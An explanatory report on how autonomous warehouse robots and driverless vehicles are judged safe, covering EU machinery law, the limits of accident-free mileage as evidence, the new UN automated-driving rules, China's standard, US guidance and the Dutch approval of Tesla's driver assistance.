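# Safety assurance for autonomous robots and vehicles across countries and suppliers

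## How machines are judged safe, and what autonomy changes

Safety assurance is the evidence and argument that justify other people's confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For most of industrial history, the system was a machine with a person at the controls or a fence around it, and engineers could list in advance nearly everything it would do. Autonomous robots and vehicles work out their own movements from sensor readings, often using software that engineers trained on examples instead of writing rule by rule. They also tend to contain parts from several firms and to be sold in several countries, each with its own way of allowing products onto the market.

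### One robot from four firms

A robot that picks boxes off warehouse shelves may involve four firms. One makes the wheeled base and the arm on top, a second makes the camera, a third writes the control software, and a fourth puts everything together on site. The customer might run one robot in Germany and another in Ohio.

The arm can crush a hand against a shelf, which is a hazard, or possible source of harm. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), a machinery law due to replace a 2006 directive in January 2027, uses risk to decide which kinds of machine need stricter checks. The factors include whether the injury would heal, how many people it might affect, how often and how long they are near the danger, and whether they could get out of the way. The hazard is the same whether the arm is behind a locked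 gate or in an aisle full of workers, but the risk is much higher in the aisle.

To reduce the risk, the fourth firm might add a laser scanner that stops the robot when anyone comes within a metre. The scanner and brakes together perform a safety function, which is a protective function whose failure could increase the risk. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control systems like this one working correctly or failing safely. For example, the robot should stop if the scanner's cable breaks. Engineers grade the reliability of a safety function by its performance level, from a (lowest) to e (highest). The grade covers only how reliably the robot stops when someone comes within a metre, not whether a metre is the right distance.

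All of this holds only within a system's operational design domain, the set of conditions (places, speeds, weather, people present) for which engineers designed it. The term comes from driving, but Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy, also applies it to warehouses, where a developer may have validated a mobile robot for mapped aisles with the expected lighting, floors and foot traffic, but not for the loading dock next door.

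A safety case combines these pieces into a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that a system is acceptably safe in a defined setting. For the warehouse robot, the top claim might be that it will not injure anyone in the aisles. The argument would split that claim into detecting people, stopping in time and keeping hold of the load, and the evidence would include braking tests on the warehouse's own floor. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, describes its safety case as an explanation of the system, the methods and metrics used to validate it, and the test results.

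A firm's legal duties depend on its role, and the everyday names for these roles only loosely match the legal ones. In EU machinery law, the manufacturer is whoever makes a product, or has it made, and markets it under its own name. A firm that builds a machine for its own use is also a manufacturer. The maker of the base and arm is usually called a supplier. If its product cannot do any particular job until someone adds a camera and a program, the law treats it as "partly completed machinery", which has its own procedure and need not meet every requirement. The fourth firm, the integrator, usually becomes the manufacturer of the whole machine because it combines the parts to do a particular job. The European Union expects manufacturers to assess both the components and how they interact. The software firm may be a manufacturer too, since software that performs a safety function and is sold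 separately is a safety component.

The operator is the business that uses the robot, here the warehouse company. (The regulation's "economic operators" are instead the manufacturer, its authorised representative, the importer and the distributor.) An operator can still take on a manufacturer's duties if it makes a substantial modification, which is a change that the manufacturer did not foresee and that adds enough danger to require new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change must carry out a new conformity assessment. In practice, however, responsibilities are less clear. MLex (2026), reporting from an AI summit in Singapore, described operational responsibility for such machines as fragmented among AI developers, robot makers, chip suppliers, infrastructure operators and platform companies.

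### Three routes to market

Under type approval, a public authority examines a design before sale, and its approval covers every product built to that design. The EU approves cars this way, which is why its machinery regulation excludes them. Type approval provides an independent check before a product can hurt anyone, but the authority needs a rule or test to check the product against, and a new kind of product may have to wait until one exists.

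Under self-certification, the manufacturer declares that its product meets the rules and the authority checks afterwards. The United States uses this system for cars. Its road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), does not approve models in advance but can investigate defects and order recalls. A new design can reach the road quickly unless it conflicts with a written standard, such as one that assumes a human driver. According to Freshfields' *Embodied AI decoded #1* (2026), NHTSA is proposing to amend such standards and has exempted one robotaxi maker so that it can run vehicles without certain manual controls.

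The EU uses conformity assessment for machinery. The manufacturer shows that its product meets the essential health and safety requirements, prepares technical documentation, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. Often it does all this alone, through a procedure called internal production control. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU state appoints to assess products before sale. EU-OSHA (2025), the EU's workplace safety agency, lists the other procedures: type-examination, where the notified body examines the design; full quality assurance, where it assesses the manufacturer's quality system; and unit verification, where it checks a single machine. Conformity assessment is close to self-certification when no notified body is involved. It resembles type approval when one is, although the assessor is not a public authority and the manufacturer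 must still show conformity.

The European Parliament's summary of the law lists six categories of machinery that must undergo outside assessment. Some are purely mechanical, such as lifts for servicing vehicles. A newer category is safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning.

In Germany, the integrator signs the declaration for the warehouse robot. The integrator can probably do this without a notified body if the learned software only chooses boxes and a conventional laser scanner protects people, but may well need one if the learned software itself decides when to stop for a person. The German paperwork has no direct counterpart in Ohio. Freshfields describes American law on such machines as a mix of sector regulators and a growing body of state statutes, with no comprehensive federal AI law. In Vietnam, a hospital robot that counted as high-risk would need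 a conformity evaluation, with the result registered in a national database.

### Why learned software is hard to certify

In the older method, engineers write down what the control system must do, list the ways each part can fail, and show that every dangerous failure either makes the machine stop or is rare enough to accept.

With learned software, the chain is weak from the start because nobody can write a complete specification. For example, no description of how people look to a camera covers every case, such as a worker in a reflective vest crouching behind a pallet. Engineers instead supply examples, and the software learns from them how to recognize a person. A tester can try the software on a hundred thousand pictures and still be unsure whether it will get the next one right.

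Exponent points out that a system can also produce a bad outcome when nothing has broken, because it functions as intended but meets an unfamiliar scene. Engineers call this functional insufficiency, and a separate standard, ISO 21448, covers it. Exponent adds uncertainty, biased data and variable model behaviour as risks particular to AI. In the warehouse example, the software could mistake the crouching worker for a sack even though the lens is clean, the processor is working and every self-test passes. A list of broken parts would not include that accident. A second camera running the same software would offer little protection, since it is likely to make the same mistake at the same moment. That would be a common-cause failure, in which one fault or event disables many units, or several safeguards, together.

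A faulty software update can reach every robot in a fleet overnight, whereas brakes wear out on one robot at a time. Updates also make the original safety assessment a less reliable guide, because the robot no longer runs the software that the assessor examined. Under the European Union's approach, the manufacturer's risk assessment should cover the updates it foresees at the time of sale, along with any intended evolution in the machine's behaviour. This is sensible but limited, because a manufacturer knows that it will send out updates but seldom knows what the one in three years' time will contain.

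It is also unclear which software the law covers. Intertek (2025), a testing firm, notes that the regulation contains no technical definition of "self-evolving behaviour". The phrase might cover only software that keeps learning after deployment, or it might also include software that learned during training and then stayed fixed, which is far more common. The narrow reading would exempt most learned safety components from the compulsory outside check. But a fixed network lacks a specification just as one that keeps learning does, and it can fail in the same way with no part broken. The wide reading therefore fits the engineering problem better, though it would give notified bodies much more work.

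Engineers can keep learned software within limits that they can verify by older methods. Exponent recommends fixed bounds on speed, force and stopping distance, with monitoring that triggers a fallback when the machine approaches them. This suits a slow warehouse robot, because a simple device can enforce the rule "stop if anything is within a metre". It works much less well for a car at motorway speed, which has to tell a plastic bag from a child while both are still far away. The car's safety therefore depends on the learned perception itself.

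Others want certification to continue after sale. A book chapter, *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth* (2025), proposes "dynamic certification", a regulatory framework that adapts as a system evolves. *Emerging Risks from Embodied AI Require Urgent Policy Action* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing policies for industrial robots and autonomous vehicles leave gaps, and calls for mandatory testing and certification. The EU's separate AI Act will add duties for high-risk systems, but according to Freshfields these will not start until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products that need third-party assessment.

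### Stopping, or carrying on

When a warehouse robot's computer crashes, the drive loses power, the brakes clamp and the robot stays still until a person attends to it. Standing still is a safe state, provided the brakes also hold up the arm and its load. Much of machine safety relies on the machine being able to reach such a state at any moment.

A car in the middle lane of a motorway can't reach a safe state so quickly. If it stops dead, it leaves its passengers in front of fast traffic. After a fault, it has to keep steering, braking and sensing long enough to get out of the way. A system that can do this is called fail-operational. The UN's driving rules call the stable, lower-risk state at the end of this manoeuvre a mitigated risk condition. At Level 4 on the industry's 0-to-5 scale of driving automation, the system must manage the fallback itself within its operational design domain,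 the conditions it is designed to drive in.

A machine that must keep operating after a fault costs more than one that can stop, and its safety is harder to prove. A spring that clamps the brakes when power fails is cheap and easy to analyse. To keep steering, a vehicle needs a second motor, a second power supply and probably a second computer, and engineers must then show that no single event can disable both sets. Learned software complicates the choice of backup, because an identical copy has the same weaknesses and a simpler, different program will usually drive less well.

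### How little a clean record proves

Developers often cite a long run without accidents as evidence of safety. Such a run puts an upper bound on the accident rate. If each trial (a mile, say, or an hour of work) has the same small chance p of an accident, independent of the others, the chance of n trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very nearly e^(−pn). The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which an accident-free run would happen only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−pn) to 0.05 gives pn = ln 20, or about 3, so the upper bound is about 3/n.

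If the warehouse robot runs for 10,000 hours without an injury, the bound is 3 injuries per 10,000 hours. The record therefore cannot rule out an injury about every 3,300 hours, which is less than five months of running day and night.

Road deaths are far rarer per mile, so more driving is needed to measure them. At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, showing with 95% confidence that a vehicle is no deadlier than human drivers would take about 250 million miles without a death. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, used the 2013 rate of 1.09 and arrived at 275 million. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

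The latest official estimate, in NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (10 November 2026), is 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles for the first half of 2026. That raises the requirement to about 294 million miles, because a machine must drive farther to show that it matches safer human drivers. Half-year figures may run a little low. The estimate for the first half of 2025 was 1.05, while the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) gives 1.10 for the full year, which would require about 273 million miles.

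These are also the easiest cases, because they assume a test without failures. With a single death, the required distance would rise from 294 million miles to about 465 million. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a death rate near the human one to within 20% would require 96 deaths over about 8.8 billion miles of driving. They concluded that test driving alone cannot establish safety before release.

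Waymo has since covered a comparable distance, in commercial service with paying passengers rather than in trials. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo says this is too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths, so it doesn't publish a separate one, but it does not claim that there were no deaths. Even zero deaths over that distance would show only that the rate was below about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. The national average is also a poor benchmark for city ride-hailing because it includes motorways and country roads. Waymo compares itself with human drivers in the areas where it operates.

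Crashes and injuries are more frequent than deaths, so differences in their rates can be detected sooner. Waymo reports 0.01 crashes involving a serious injury or worse per million miles, against a human benchmark of 0.21, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. The company made these comparisons itself, but they are based on crash reports that it must file with NHTSA and that other researchers can check. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) covers an independent study of roughly 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers. This is strong evidence about injuries and crashes. Extending it to deaths requires assuming that rare fatal failures decline along with the common ones, which is plausible, but too few miles have been driven to confirm it yet.

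The arithmetic also assumes that the failure rate, p, is constant. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) warn in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that this may not hold when developers update the software or the surroundings change. One of them, Lorenzo Strigini, wrote in a mailing-list exchange quoted in Jones (2025), *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that the RAND calculation assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used". Waymo pools the miles from many software releases, because splitting them up would leave too few for each, so its totals may include very few miles from the newest release.

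Developers can stage rare events in simulation or on a test track instead of waiting for them to happen, which reveals failures quickly. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source automated driving system, and found that it had 6 of 14 driving competencies. It crashed about three times per thousand miles, roughly a thousand times the human average. Successful tests are harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues explain that to turn passed scenarios into an accident rate, testers must weight each scenario by how often it occurs on real roads, which they rarely know. Finding many faults also doesn't necessarily make a vehicle much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years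 of operation.

Waymo decides whether to release new software by checking each candidate against acceptance criteria under its safety framework and safety case, rather than by relying on the miles its vehicles have driven. After release, it uses the crash record to test whether that decision was sound.

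## One UN safety case for driverless vehicles in many countries

Waymo judges its safety case against criteria it chose itself. On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved rules that will require makers of driverless vehicles in many countries to submit such a case to an outside authority. The forum is part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), though China, Japan and the United States also take part. The rules consist of two closely matched texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26). Both cover automated driving systems (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while active.

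UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists manufacturers' main duties. They must run a safety management system, meaning audited processes for finding, reducing and tracking risk throughout the product's life. They must also use credible test methods, fit a data recorder and monitor their vehicles after sale. Finally, they must show that the automated driving system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human.

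Regulation No. 185 can enter into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The United Nations (2026) sent member countries formal notice of the Regulation on 30 July. It will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of those countries object within six months, and it enters into force on the day of adoption. Until then it is legally a draft, and no authority can grant an approval under it. GTR 26 has no such waiting period, because the June vote established it. Press accounts gave different dates for the rules. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gave January 2027, while UN News expected them to enter into force in about a month.

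### Why there are two texts

Regulation No. 185 is part of a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's type approvals. If the British authority approves a driverless taxi, Germany and Japan must accept the approval without repeating the examination, provided they apply the Regulation. A member is not bound by the Regulation if it objects or gives notice that it will not apply it yet.

Mutual recognition of approvals is of little use to a country that does not approve cars before sale. The United States, which relies on self-certification, belongs instead to a 1998 agreement whose members settle the technical content together and then each decide how to bring it into national law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that after a vote, each member is expected to start incorporating all or part of the text, and a member that finds it cannot do so sends the forum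 a written notice giving the reason. An American vote for GTR 26 therefore places no duty on American manufacturers. Canada and China also belong only to the 1998 agreement, while the EU, Japan and the UK belong to both.

A late edit to GTR 26 reflects the difference. The drafters replaced "approval authority or its designated technical service" with "assessment" in one paragraph, according to *Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139* (2026) from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects documents on vehicle rules. The text has to make sense in countries that have no approval authority.

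For European manufacturers, the Regulation could open a larger market. The EU already has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, but only for small series. A text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, gives the limit as 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type and lifts it first for automated valet parking, where an empty car parks itself. (The EU can also approve new technology by exception, the route that matters for Tesla's driver assistance.)

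### One application, step by step

Suppose a British firm applies to the UK's Vehicle Certification Agency for approval of a small driverless taxi with no steering wheel. Until recently, the taxi would have failed older rules that assume a driver's seat and controls. In June the forum also amended about 90 existing UN regulations so that they still apply to such vehicles.

The authority audits the firm as well as the taxi. It examines the firm's safety management system, including its safety policy, who is responsible for what, how staff identify and reduce risks, and how they learn about problems. Software updates make a one-off examination of the taxi unreliable, so the audit covers how the firm decides whether new software is fit to release.

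An audit like this can easily become a check on paperwork. In July 2026 the group drafting official guidance on the two texts considered replacing a passage that expected firms to actively develop and maintain competence through structured training. The proposed replacement, as GlobalAutoRegs summarises it, focuses on whether firms have training plans and maintain them. A firm could pass on that point even if its engineers were poorly trained.

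The firm next writes the safety case. It describes the taxi's operational design domain, perhaps the streets of one city at up to 50 km/h, in daylight or darkness but not in snow, and sets out its claims, the argument for them and the evidence. It must also explain how it chose test scenarios that cover the situations the taxi can reasonably be expected to meet. An annex to the rules helps by listing how pedestrians, cyclists and animals may behave. The advocacy group Sentient Futures wanted animals to count formally as road users, and some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects.

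The firm also has to decide what "competent and careful human driver" means for its taxi. A UK proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) allows two approaches. One uses a reference driver, typically a model with a set reaction time and braking force, and checks whether the ADS avoids the collisions that this driver would avoid. The other assesses behaviour, such as whether the taxi slows when a parked van hides a crossing. The reference driver gives clearer results but mostly covers the last seconds before a crash, and careful drivers avoid most trouble earlier. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes a study design in which expert assessors ride with human drivers and record their opinion of the driving. Such a study could help with the behavioural approach.

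Much of the evidence will come from simulation, so the firm must show that its simulations are credible. A paragraph added in June 2026 requires the firm to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. For example, a simulator might reproduce the movements of other cars accurately but model rain crudely. Its results could support a claim about merging into traffic, but not one about detecting a cyclist in heavy rain.

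Track and road tests then check a sample of the safety case's predictions against how the real taxi behaves. The GTR's detailed provisions on confirmatory track testing apply only when someone conducts or requires such a test. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's co-chair of the drafting group presented the drafts in March 2026 and said they rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

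This order of priorities follows from the weakness of each kind of test. Simulation covers many situations but may be wrong about all of them in the same way. A test track is real but nearly empty, and road driving is realistic but seldom produces the dangerous moments that matter most. The law firm Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation* concludes that no single method is sufficient. However, combining methods does not necessarily fill the gaps. If the simulator and the track tests both leave out children on scooters, good results from both are not evidence that the vehicle can handle them safely.

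If the authority is satisfied, it grants the approval, and the other countries that apply the Regulation must recognise it. The firm's duties continue as long as the taxis are in use.

### What the vehicle must do after a fault

AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that the rules divide automated driving features into two classes. An ADSF-1 feature has a fallback user, a person in the vehicle who must take over when the system requests it. The system must check that this person is ready before it hands over control. An ADSF-2 feature, like the one in the taxi, has no fallback user.

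If the fallback user does not respond, or there isn't one, the vehicle must bring itself to a mitigated risk condition (a stable, lower-risk state). The manufacturer describes in advance how each feature responds to failures. The taxi might have a second brake controller, or a second perception system of a different design. It might also limit how it drives, for instance by finishing the trip at low speed on quiet streets.

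A table annexed to the GTR gives a deceleration of 4 m/s² in connection with the fallback, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139*. At that rate, a car going 108 km/h needs 7.5 seconds and about 113 metres to stop. Most cars can brake about twice as hard on a dry road, so braking at 4 m/s² is firm but gives the traffic behind a chance to react.

Where the vehicle may stop is less clear. The engineering association SAE wrote in April 2026 that features of both classes must aim to stop in a safe location and comply with traffic rules after leaving their operational design domain. It was correcting draft guidance that had suggested a lower standard for one class (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026). Canada has since proposed that manufacturers list "possible vehicle resting positions", and gives stopping in the lane, on the shoulder and in a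 parking spot as examples. Stopping in the lane is probably safe enough for a taxi on a quiet street at night, but not just beyond a blind bend. Canada would also require the ADS to select a mitigated risk condition, not just try to reach one, which comes closer to the real problem of choosing the best stop available.

In a paper for the October 2026 meeting, the UK listed more open questions about the definition, including how to assess the risk of a stopped vehicle, whether the feature should then switch itself off and what duties continue after the stop. A vehicle might stop after a collision, a fault or a remote command, and the same answers seem unlikely to suit all three cases.

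The rules for handing control back to a person are also unfinished. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, submitted amendments for the same meeting. They point out that the text does not clearly define when a system-initiated handover begins, and they fear that a system could leave an unprepared person in charge. They want the ADS to reduce its control gradually as the person takes over, and to bring the vehicle to a mitigated risk condition when there is too little time for a safe transfer.

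### What the manufacturer reports and the recorder keeps

After approval, the manufacturer must report safety-related incidents and system failures. Annex 3 of the Regulation and Annex 1 of the GTR list the reportable occurrences, such as failure to achieve a mitigated risk condition when one was necessary. The draft guidance adds report templates and thresholds.

SAE noted in GlobalAutoRegs' *Failure to achieve an MRC* (2026) that this item does not require a report when the vehicle reaches a mitigated risk condition in an "unsafe place", a term the rules don't define, or when it comes into conflict with other traffic on the way there. If the British taxi stopped on a tram track exactly as its safety case foresaw, and no tram hit it, the firm would have no failure to report under this item. In July the guidance group removed its provisions on the choice of stopping place and postponed dealing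 with cases where that choice contributes to a crash. Robotaxis have already shown that stopping in a bad place is one of the likelier ways for a cautious driverless car to cause harm.

Crash reports arrive slowly, for the statistical reasons that Kalra and Paddock worked out, so regulators also want earlier signs of trouble. The European Commission presented research on such indicators in October 2026. The research used 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a large American study that recorded ordinary people driving. Each indicator's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832.

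These scores are good, but partly because the gap closes in almost every rear-end crash. They don't show that a fleet with more short gaps will later have more crashes. The drivers in the study were also human, and an ADS may follow safely at short gaps because it reacts faster, or keep long gaps and fail in a way no human would. The indicators would need testing on automated fleets before a regulator could treat them as a warning.

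The data recorder, called the data storage system for automated driving, helps investigators reconstruct individual events. It differs from the event data recorder found in many cars, which captures the vehicle's motion around a crash. Under an earlier UN regulation on automated lane keeping, the automated-driving recorder logged events such as when the system was switched on and when it asked the driver to take over, so investigators could tell whether a person or the system was driving. The GTR now also requires visual images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. Images could show whether the crouching warehouse worker of the previous section, or a pedestrian in the same position, was visible.

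Pictures show what was in front of the vehicle but not why the software did not respond to it. The UK also put forward three possible solutions to the unsolved questions about what the recorder should keep once a driverless vehicle has left its operational design domain. Work on whether crash recorders survive severe impacts is due to produce a proposal in April 2027.

### China's mandatory standard and America's voluntary guidance

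China published its own standard, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026, the same day as the UN notice. It applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. It covers Level 3 systems, where a person must take over on request, and Level 4 systems, which need no such person. It does not cover automatic parking.

The industry ministry's account, in Legal Daily's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026), shows that the standard shares much with the GTR. The ADS must perform at least as well as a qualified and attentive driver, and the assessment examines the manufacturer's safety processes and safety file. Third-party laboratories then run confirmatory tests on tracks, on roads and in simulation, using three national test standards. The ministry says China has also created a uniform system of test scenarios, with more detailed requirements for each level of automation than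 the GTR has.

A Chinese assessor can therefore compare two manufacturers' vehicles on the same scenarios, which is harder when each manufacturer selects its own. But manufacturers know the scenarios in advance, and a company could improve its software on them without making it much better elsewhere, so China is sensible to examine the safety file as well. The British firm would have to go through this process to sell its taxi in China, because China is not in the 1958 agreement and has no duty to recognise the UK's approval. The firm could probably reuse much of its safety case.

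The US federal government is taking a voluntary approach. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) notes that the federal safety standards do not explicitly address fully driverless systems, while the states control testing and deployment. NHTSA is updating its guidance on ADS and is accepting comments from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2027, though it may extend that period. It plans to release drafts one chapter at a time. The 15 possible topics include safety management systems, safety cases, validation, data reporting and remote assistance, where a person elsewhere advises the vehicle.

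Several of these topics match parts of the GTR, so an American company may well write a document that a British or Chinese assessor would recognise. But under voluntary guidance, it could also write a weak document, or none, and still sell its vehicles if they met the existing standards. The guidance would matter more if states or insurers asked for the same safety case before letting vehicles operate. Some may, since this would save them from inventing their own tests.

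### What remains unsettled

A second drafting group takes over the two texts at a meeting in The Hague on 7–11 December 2026. Draft amendments are planned for January 2028 and final proposals for January 2029. The first approvals will therefore be based on the current wording, and papers from the October 2026 meeting in Sydney show where it may cause problems.

One paper, from the UK and its Vehicle Certification Agency, discusses approving an ADS as a separate technical unit. The UN system already approves many parts this way. A tyre maker obtains approval for a tyre, and any carmaker can fit it without proving again that it is sound. A company that sells one driving system to five car brands would like the same treatment. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the paper describes two benefits, an independent audit of the supplier and no need to repeat assessments for each vehicle type.

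A driving system is much harder to separate from its vehicle than a tyre is. With the same software, a heavier van will take longer to stop, and sensors mounted lower down may detect less. The UK paper warns that the requirements are difficult to split, that a supplier might withhold information from the vehicle manufacturer and that legal responsibility could become unclear. It suggests a flexible arrangement in which both firms meet requirements for safety management and the ADS is still validated in vehicles. That seems to be the minimum needed for safety. Without a test of each combination, the supplier could show that its software was good and the carmaker that its brakes were good, but nobody would have checked that the software was right for those brakes.

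Japan raised the problem of end-to-end driving, where a single AI model performs the whole task from perception to decision. Older designs usually have separate modules, so an engineer can measure how often the perception module misses a pedestrian and then examine how the planning module responds. An end-to-end model may have no intermediate point at which to take such a measurement. Japan's paper lists advantages including flexible responses in traffic and lower costs from relying less on detailed maps. It also lists concerns about hidden decision-making, behaviour that engineers cannot reproduce and accidents whose cause investigators cannot find.

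Neither UN text bans end-to-end systems. The drafters' mandate is to write technology-neutral rules, so an end-to-end vehicle can in principle pass by driving well in tests. However, its safety case would have less support, because its maker has to argue mainly from observed behaviour, whereas the maker of a modular system can argue from the safety of the parts to the safety of the whole. As Zhao and colleagues explained, it is hard to derive an accident rate from passed scenarios. Japan asks for a discussion of the issues first, then of possible special requirements, and only then of changes to the text.

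The Netherlands has proposed an AI management system that would regulate how companies handle training data, model development, changes and monitoring. One stated advantage is that authorities would not have to re-approve each model update. This would suit small corrections, but retraining an end-to-end model can change its behaviour in situations the engineers did not mean to affect. The manufacturer would therefore have to repeat a broad set of tests after each update, even if no authority required them.

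The third problem is the wording of Regulation No. 185. Sections 6 and 7 set out the requirements and section 8 describes how to assess them, but according to another UK paper, the lists do not match. Some requirements have no specific assessment, so one authority might demand test results where another accepts a paragraph of explanation. There are also assessments with no corresponding requirement. The paper's options are to keep section 8 as it is, align it with the requirements, simplify it, merge it into other sections or remove it. Aligning it would be slow, but removing it would leave authorities with even less shared guidance on assessment.

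### Could two authorities reach different verdicts?

Because there is no numerical pass mark, two authorities could disagree about the same safety case. One might accept a reference driver who brakes three-quarters of a second after a child appears near a school, while the other might think a careful driver would already have slowed down. Both could use the text to defend their verdict. Under guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the manufacturer explains how it applies the human-driver standard, and no single approach is presumed to be better. The German trade magazine Autohaus, in *UN-Zulassungsregeln für autonome Autos*, calls the demands on driving skill modest.

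The disagreement matters because, under mutual recognition, a manufacturer needs only one approval to reach every country that applies the Regulation. It therefore has a reason to choose the authority that is easiest to satisfy, and other authorities cannot simply repeat the examination. In January 2026 Switzerland asked whether the draft's paragraph on the competencies of approval authorities also applied to authorities that receive an approval. The UK replied that it applied only to those that grant one.

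Supporters of the approach can answer that the death rate, the number people most want, cannot be known at the time of approval because test driving is too short to measure it. Regulators could set a pass mark on a fixed test, but it would measure something narrower, and a mark that suited a slow city shuttle would suit a motorway lorry badly. In comments on the draft GTR, the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, whose members run licensing and registration in the states, told NHTSA that it supports performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones (AAMVA, 2026). Monitoring in service also lets authorities find out whether they were too lenient.

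This is a good answer to the demand for a single number, but it is less convincing on consistency, because monitoring reveals a lenient approval only after the vehicles are on the road. Shared scenarios like China's could partly solve this problem. If every authority ran the same minimum set of tests, a vehicle that failed in one country would fail in all of them. A vehicle that passed would still need a safety case covering everything else.

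Authorities can also compare judgements before finalising them. The forum has set up a workshop, which first met on 15 October 2026, where countries discuss how they apply the rules. The official guidance should also help, although it creates no new obligations and its adoption is planned for March 2027, about two months after the Regulation can enter into force.

The UN's cyber security regulation, No. 155, offers a stronger model. Under its guidance, as described by GlobalAutoRegs, an authority uploads its information at least 14 days before granting a first approval, and other authorities can comment. A proposal before another UN group would go further for approvals that cover several territories, requiring 30 days' notice to the receiving authorities and setting up a procedure for disputes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the carmakers' and suppliers' associations, OICA and CLEPA, oppose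 compulsory notice but would share safety documents during the approval process, along with a list of the territories whose rules the vehicle meets.

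## Tesla's driver assistance in Europe and the limits of mutual recognition

Tesla's driver assistance system steers, controls speed and overtakes, but the driver must watch the road the whole time and remains responsible for everything the car does. Heise's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands* places the system at Level 2 on the 0-to-5 scale, two steps below a robotaxi, so UN Regulation No. 185 does not cover it. Tesla introduced it in Europe as Full Self-Driving (FSD) Supervised and renamed it Tesla Assisted Driving in autumn 2026.

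The case also matters for driverless cars because it shows whether other countries will accept one authority's judgement of AI driving software. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved the system on 10 April 2026. By late November, 12 of the EU's 27 states, including the Netherlands, allowed it, while others had spent months pressing for changes.

### The exception for new technology

UN Regulation No. 171 sets the ordinary rules for driver control assistance systems, which steer and control speed together but legally only assist a human driver. According to Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026), Tesla's system departs from the current rules in three ways. Most such systems require the driver's hands on the wheel, and although authorities can already approve hands-off driving on motorways, Tesla's system also allows it on city streets and country roads. The system can also adapt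 its speed to the surrounding traffic when it cannot reliably determine the speed limit. It is also an end-to-end system, and some of the rules are written for separate functions that it doesn't have.

Tesla therefore needed an exception. Article 39 of Regulation (EU) 2018/858, the EU's law on vehicle approval, lets an authority approve new technology that conflicts with existing requirements. The applicant must show that the technology provides at least the same level of safety and environmental protection as those requirements. Ford used the same article for its hands-off motorway system, BlueCruise.

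An approval under Article 39 is at first provisional and valid only in the state that grants it, though other states may choose to recognise it. The European Commission then decides whether to authorise it for the whole EU, after national officials vote in the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles. Authorisation needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A rejection would also end the national approvals, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* says they would lapse after six months.

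The duty of mutual recognition under the UN's 1958 agreement did not apply, so Tesla and RDW had to persuade the other governments, which could ask for something in return.

### What the Dutch figures can show

RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, which followed a parliamentary discussion on 16 June, describes an assessment that took more than 18 months. RDW reports over 1,000 test runs of its own, more than 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, and data from 1.8 million km driven in Europe with the system.

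The 18 months and 3,000 hours of effort make it unlikely that RDW simply accepted Tesla's account, but they don't show how well the system drove. The test runs are more informative because RDW used its own equipment and covered busy city traffic, many types of road and extreme weather. But RDW's explanation doesn't give the results, and even 1,000 runs without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of about 3 in 1,000 on similar runs.

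RDW's testers cannot have driven most of the 1.8 million km, since covering it all in 3,000 hours would mean averaging 600 km/h. Averaging 50 km/h, they would have driven about 150,000 km. The rest presumably came from Tesla's test vehicles. RDW says it checked that Tesla's data were complete, verifiable and accurate. It also says its own data experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis.

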